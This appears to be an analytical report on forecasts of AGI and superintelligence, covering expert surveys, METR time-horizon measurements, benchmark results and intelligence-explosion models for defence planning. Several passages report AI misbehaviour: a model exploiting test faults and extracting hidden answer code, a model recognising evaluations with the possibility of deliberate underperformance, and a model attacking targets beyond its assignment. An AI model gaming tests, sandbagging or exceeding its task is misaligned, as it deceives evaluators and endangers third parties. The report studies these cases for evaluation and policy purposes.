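Forecasts made in 2026 for very capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Most surveys collect forecasts of AGI, meaning AI that matches or beats skilled workers. A few people try to predict when AI will be able to do AI research without humans. Hardly anyone has asked a large group of experts when superintelligence might arrive or how long after AGI it would come, though deterrence policy depends more on the arrival of superintelligence than on the other dates.

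### How forecasters get their numbers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 percent replied and the analysis included 1,580 respondents, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less, which probably makes the survey's dates later than they would otherwise be. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff, though the company staff may be wrong.

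Wording can change a survey's answer by decades. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave the same chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date ought to be no later than the first, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, discusses a similar gap in the survey's previous wave and says that full automation also requires economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey asked when automation would be possible, not when employers would adopt it.

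The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability panelists gave that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect that to happen if it does. The median expert answers were 80 percent and 2050. The second figure leaves out the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039, so the experts think AGI is more likely than not by sometime in the later 2050s.

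An earlier FRI question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario came close to AGI, leaving no suitable option for panelists who expected less. The question also asked what share of the panel would later pick each scenario, rather than how likely the scenario was. FRI reworded its report after critics noticed this.

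Metaculus, a public forecasting website, pools the predictions of volunteers, who can update them at any time. As of July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters had answered its question on "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 had answered the one on the "first general AI system". Each question names tests that a system must pass, which makes the outcome checkable, but a system might pass them and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Volunteers also choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI questions are probably more impressed by AI than the average person.

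The AI Futures Project forecasts with models rather than surveys. It extends the trend in something measurable, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate), and allows for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasts still depend on a good deal of judgement, because the forecasters must decide how long a time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that time horizon from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That change and a faster estimated trend helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to full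 automation. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up AI companies' own programmers. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real work, where tasks are messier.

Insiders mostly rely on judgement. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that he was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought it might come within a few, according to the blogger Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. By this phrase Amodei means a vast number of AI systems working at the level of top experts. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, gave recursive self-improvement a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, as Shapira (2026) noted in May in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*. Both men can see unreleased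 models, but they also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress. Anthropic went public in November, by Zvi's account, and its shares are worth more if investors believe its product will soon be enormously powerful.

Paul Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 16 November, speaking for himself, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if nobody slows down, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen, so he seems unlikely to be promoting OpenAI. But he has worried about AI takeover for a decade, which is another source of bias.

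Eleven days later Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel as predicting AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030.

### The forecasts compared

The table is ordered roughly from lower capability thresholds to higher ones. It also lists Cybernews's October survey of 103 AI researchers, which is included because it asks about superintelligence as well as AGI. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the survey. The AI Futures Project's November milestones come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

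| Who | When asked | Event forecast | Definition | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | One system passes set language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Harder tests, including a long Turing test and a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | October 2026 | AGI | At least as good as a well-trained human at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, 24% within 2 years, 19% in 3–5 years |
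| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Amodei, via Zvi | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | Many AI systems at the level of top experts | 90% within 10 years |
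| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | A company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Clark, via Shapira | May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | AI develops better AI | 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
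| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, via The Long Game | Late 2026 | Expert-level AI | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, via Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI on fixed hardware, gaining perhaps 10 years of progress in 6 months | 10–20% within 3 years |
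| Christiano, via Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields | 6% say it exists, 21% in 6–10 years, 13% in over 25 years |

Even the forecasts near the bottom aren't all about AI vastly better than humans. Patel says he expects "superintelligence by 2030" in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but the prediction quoted above requires only that AI equal the best experts. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best experts, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans. Only the forecasts from Christiano and the Cybernews respondents are clearly about something like superintelligence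 in this sense.

Most of these forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, as does Christiano in the forecast above. AI Impacts asks researchers to suppose that science continues without disruption. A pause, a war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment would make these forecasts too early, so governments should plan for somewhat later dates and a lower chance of early arrival.

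The November forecasts are less independent than they look because they rely on the same evidence. Early that month, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for most of the gain. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single influence on their new dates. Christiano also cited it, along with AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science research, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published report omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning. If METR has misjudged the acceleration, several of the shortest forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

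### How long after AGI?

In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked experts to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. The median estimates were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. The experts answered a decade before ChatGPT, and most were recruited from conferences on AGI and the theory of AI, whose audiences took the subject more seriously than most researchers did at the time. Still, researchers do not seem to have asked the question so directly in any later survey of comparable size.

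The Cybernews poll covers AGI and superintelligence separately. Two thirds of its respondents think AGI exists or will arrive within five years, while only 6 percent think superintelligence exists. That 6 percent is about six people, and their answer suggests that some respondents read the definition loosely. Respondents also seem unsure how AGI will come about. Over half say it needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with so many expecting it within five years, unless they also expect the breakthrough soon.

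The FRI experts' conditional median for AGI is 2050. A two-year gap between AGI and superintelligence would then put superintelligence in 2052, and a thirty-year gap would put it in 2080. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap because its forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher would do most of the remaining work itself. They could be right about that but wrong about when such a researcher will arrive, or the reverse.

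### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). This spring, FRI's panelists expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take people about three and a half hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

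In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI claimed a result on one of them in September 2026. These underestimates are a weak reason to suspect that the panel's AGI date is also too late, since passing a test is much easier than replacing a profession.

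AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 wave, then by 2059, 2047 and 2042 in later waves. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so this steady run of earlier dates suggests that respondents were reacting too slowly. The latest answers also predate the developments of 2025 and 2026.

People with short timelines have been wrong in both directions. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but Zvi judges the prediction "clearly wrong" for the world at large. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project adopted a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. It then moved its dates earlier in April, slightly earlier in August, and much earlier in November. Zvi's *Quickly,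 There's No Time* records that Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. A ministry that reset its policy with each revision would have changed course several times in a year.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is the forecast that has been most closely checked against events. In it, AI companies automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027, and its appendices give numerical forecasts. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved back to 2028, though 2027 was still his single most likely year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario's details were not meant to be individually likely, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving its account of the AI's goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

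In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. The AI 2027 scenario reaches superintelligence about 33 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take about 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75 percent about 44 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they averaged over categories, which gave a lower figure in February than the 75 percent they would have got by averaging over individual predictions.

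In November the same group said that events were running five months ahead of AI 2027. Its earlier verdict averaged many indicators, whereas this one concerns only how much AI is speeding up AI research and relies on METR's estimate for one company. That estimate surprised the forecasters. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. This miss should lower confidence in the model as well as shorten its dates, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

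### Distant medians and the next five years

A forecaster's median is the year by which they think superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. A government deciding what to build now instead needs the probability that superintelligence will arrive before a policy could be ready. Two forecasters with medians decades apart can both see a serious chance of that happening.

Take two invented forecasters at the start of 2027. Both think superintelligence could arrive by a fast route, in which AI takes over AI research and succeeds at some point in the next five years. If that fails, both expect it at some point in the following eighty years, with every year equally likely. Anna gives the fast route a 60 percent chance and Ben gives it 15 percent. Anna's median falls early in 2031. Ben's falls *t* years after the end of 2031, where

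$$0.15 + 0.85 \times \frac{t}{80} = 0.5$$

This gives *t* ≈ 33, so Ben's median is the end of 2064. He still gives about a one-in-seven chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031, and adding another three decades to his median would hardly change that. A minister who heard only the medians could miss this and might think that Anna was describing an emergency and Ben a problem for the next generation.

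Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo puts that chance at over 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI without more chips and data, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also combined a later median with some chance of early arrival. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance by 2047, 24 years after the survey, and a 10 percent chance by 2027, only four years after it.

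The philosopher Toby Ord recommends such "broad timelines" in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, but that it is a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He similarly considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027 to work, or if it fails when nothing happens that year.

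None of these sources directly estimates the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031. Kokotajlo's estimate would have to be above 50 percent, and Erdil's would be at least 10 to 20 percent if the explosion he describes reaches superintelligence. FRI's experts imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so their estimate for superintelligence eight years earlier might be only a few percent. Their record on benchmarks is a reason to go higher than that, while the AI Futures Project's frequent revisions are a reason to stay well below Kokotajlo. A planning figure near Erdil's range seems reasonable, though one good or bad year for AI research could change it substantially.

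## What tests of current AI systems show about the pace

Most of the shortest AI timelines start from measurements of existing systems, especially METR's time horizon. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed rating an AI by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people, and found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since extended that trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year, and some have extrapolated further, to superintelligence. METR's data give fair support to forecasts about month-long tasks but very little to forecasts about superintelligence.

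### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 of them. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
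2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

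The formula for the curve, which METR (2026) explained in a March post on its modelling assumptions, comes to this after a little rearranging:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half for any *β*. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an *h* of about 12 hours. If *β* were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 1 hour 10 minutes, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it has too few very short tasks to measure them accurately.

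A 12-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, not that it works alone for that long. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The success rate is an average, and the odds vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

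The first five estimates below come from METR's January 2026 table. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
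| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours | – |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' results by up to about a fifth, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. METR also warns that its test suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

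### How fast the horizon is growing

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January METR estimated it at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days for models since 2024. The new set lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line steeper although the models hadn't changed. Later estimates are around four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months in May.

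If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours (log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4).

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 |

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the dates. If the true horizon in March was only 8 hours, each date would be one doubling time later, a delay of three to six and a half months.

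METR has since published a harder suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from 16 to 40 hours between March and Astra's release in September would mean a doubling every four and a half months. But 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos Preview. If its real horizon was 20 hours, the doubling took six months, which is close to the old, slower trend. These are only two points, from different suites, so they can't establish whether the doubling time has shortened.

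### Why the horizon can't date superintelligence

METR's January suite had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none that take more than 30. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, and it thinks most of the longest estimates are too high. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change a result substantially. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did so well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems.

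The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the results were better, because the curve was steeper without the few failures on easy tasks.

Cheating is a bigger problem for these measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.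 It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

AI progress is often measured by how long the tasks an AI can do would take a person, but a tenfold increase in that length is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look less impressive. It doesn't account for the rise from 1 hour to 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, which was all in the harder range.

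Better tests could fix most of these problems, but the scale itself would still be limited. METR measures difficulty in human working time, so every task has to be one that some person could do. A system that completed every month-long programming job would be an excellent programmer, but AI vastly better than humans would have to do things that no person could do in any amount of time. To predict that kind of AI from progress in programming, a forecaster has to assume that automated programmers would greatly accelerate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but time horizon measurements can't show whether it will.

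### Other tests of capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's published scores are about 126 for GPT-4, about 142 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, which would make the doubling time a little over four months. That agrees well with the later readings of METR's trend, but it confirms the trend only weakly because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

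The index shows little sign of further acceleration in the public frontier up to September. The main evidence for further acceleration is the doubled pace at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the speed-up by faster growth in spending and other inputs.

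Some tests that were nearly impossible for AI systems became too easy to be of much use about a year later. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 percent, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because in between Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A saturated test also can't show whether a model's ability is slightly or far above what its hardest question requires.

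Results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzles that no leading model could do in March, show how much the software around a model can affect its score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses, the programs that feed a model its task and manage its memory. It scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models. But a state using the model would give it the best software available, so the higher score may be the better guide to what a rival could do with it.

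The results on hacking have the most direct military use. In May the UK AI Security Institute found that the newest models were beating the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September, according to The Next Web, it reported a test on a simulated network in which it had switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards against hacking. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, through software they depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. These figures reflect willingness as well as skill, since a model that could carry out the attack but stuck to its instructions would score zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to stockpile flaws of this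 kind for use against rival AI projects.

The models released in November improved on the previous best again. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a composite ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points. Zvi puts GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind on that ranking and level on Epoch's index. OpenAI claims that Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. If the cost claim is true, it may matter more than the gap in scores, because the same money would run more agents at once.

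### Work that a computer can't mark

The same models do worse on tasks where someone has to judge the result. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a reason much like Narayanan's. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results, is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because the results may take months to emerge.

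Epoch tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that top its index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Zvi mentions a stranger result from an Anthropic benchmark of taste in AI safety research. Once the testers remove a shortcut, scores have declined over time, and some OpenAI models do worse than chance. The newer models may have worse taste, or they may just disagree with the people who wrote the answers.

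Using evidence from inside the companies, Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If that continues, the gap will widen.

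OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more favourable. It estimates that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. Naam and OpenAI could both be right if agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their ability to finish short ones reliably. Reliability would matter more to a general staff that wanted to hand an operation to AI than to a laboratory that can run a hundred attempts and keep the best one.

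### Output, adoption and a possible slowdown

The effects are smaller still outside the laboratories. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. McKinsey found in August that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The proportion of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to census figures cited by the Minneapolis Fed.

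This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that economies absorb AI slowly. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could in principle happen inside one company while adoption elsewhere was still slow. Slow adoption might delay an explosion indirectly, if investors stopped funding data centres that earned too little.

Toby Ord gives a more technical reason to expect delay. He argues, roughly, that companies got much of their recent progress by rapidly increasing the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer before answering. These increases were cheap when both were small parts of the budget. Both are now large, so another tenfold increase is expensive, and Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

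A slowdown would delay AI's ability to do longer tasks by more than its ability to do shorter ones. If the horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 80 hours in January 2027, a month of work in May 2027 and a year of work, or 2,000 hours, in the summer of 2028. If the doubling time instead jumps to twelve months in January 2027 (an invented figure, not Ord's), month-long tasks arrive in early 2028 and year-long ones in the late summer of 2031. So even if Ord is right, governments could have little time to prepare for AI that does a month of programming, though they would have three more years to prepare for anything that requires year-long projects.

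### What a strategist can infer

A defence ministry can reasonably plan for AI that completes month-long software tasks about half the time by early 2028, since even the slowest of these trends reaches that point by then. It should assume that AI already has strong hacking skills. Neither conclusion depends on a view about superintelligence, and both support the cyber defence work that Danzig and the RAND researchers recommend.

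The tests justify a smaller change to estimates of when superintelligence will arrive. An early arrival is harder to dismiss because AI has kept improving at work whose results can be checked, which makes up a large part of AI research. But the tests also show that AI's judgement remains weak, and the rest of that research may depend on judgement. Together, these results seem to justify putting the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 above the few percent that FRI's experts imply, but well below the 50 percent or more that Kokotajlo would give.

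No current test measures whether AI-accelerated research will keep accelerating or run short of chips and good ideas. Public benchmarks also don't test the abilities that would make superintelligence decisive in war, such as finding submarines or disabling a nuclear arsenal, so a model could top every ranking mentioned here without changing the military balance.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. METR cautions that its published results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and companies use some models internally before releasing them. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being evaluated. A model that knows it is being tested could behave differently or deliberately score lower, and a lower score would lead a government relying on it to underestimate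 the model's abilities.

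## How much warning governments would get

Fully automated AI research, the capability that matters most for MAIM, would probably be the clearest sign that superintelligence was coming. If superintelligence followed about a year later, as Hendrycks has imagined, governments would have to make most of their preparations before seeing that sign. If it took ten years, they could wait until they saw it.

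### Why AI research might speed itself up

Researchers usually study this question by assuming that the number of chips stays fixed. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can deploy better software almost at once. In Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that better software alone could make AI progress accelerate once AI has automated AI research.

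If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries have already been made by then, so the next improvement takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far.

Suppose past research totals 100 units of effort and the AI workforce now supplies 100 units a year. Each time efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too.

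| *r* | Total effort must grow by | First doubling takes | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

With an *r* of 0.5, the first doubling needs 300 more units of effort, which takes three years. The second needs another 1,200 units from a workforce only twice as large, so it takes six years, and progress continues but slows. With an *r* of 2, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In practice, *r* could not stay above 1 forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

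The best-known recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It relies on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. These estimates are shaky. Two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and the study measured research effort by counting people who had published papers. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on the extra computing power, which would make the true *r* lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make it higher.

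To turn *r* into a speed, Chan and colleagues use the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research labour. *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and *λ* measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. After full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Averaging the three subfields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and with those values each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

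A *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel more than doubles their progress, even though one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. With *r* unchanged and *λ* set to 1, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

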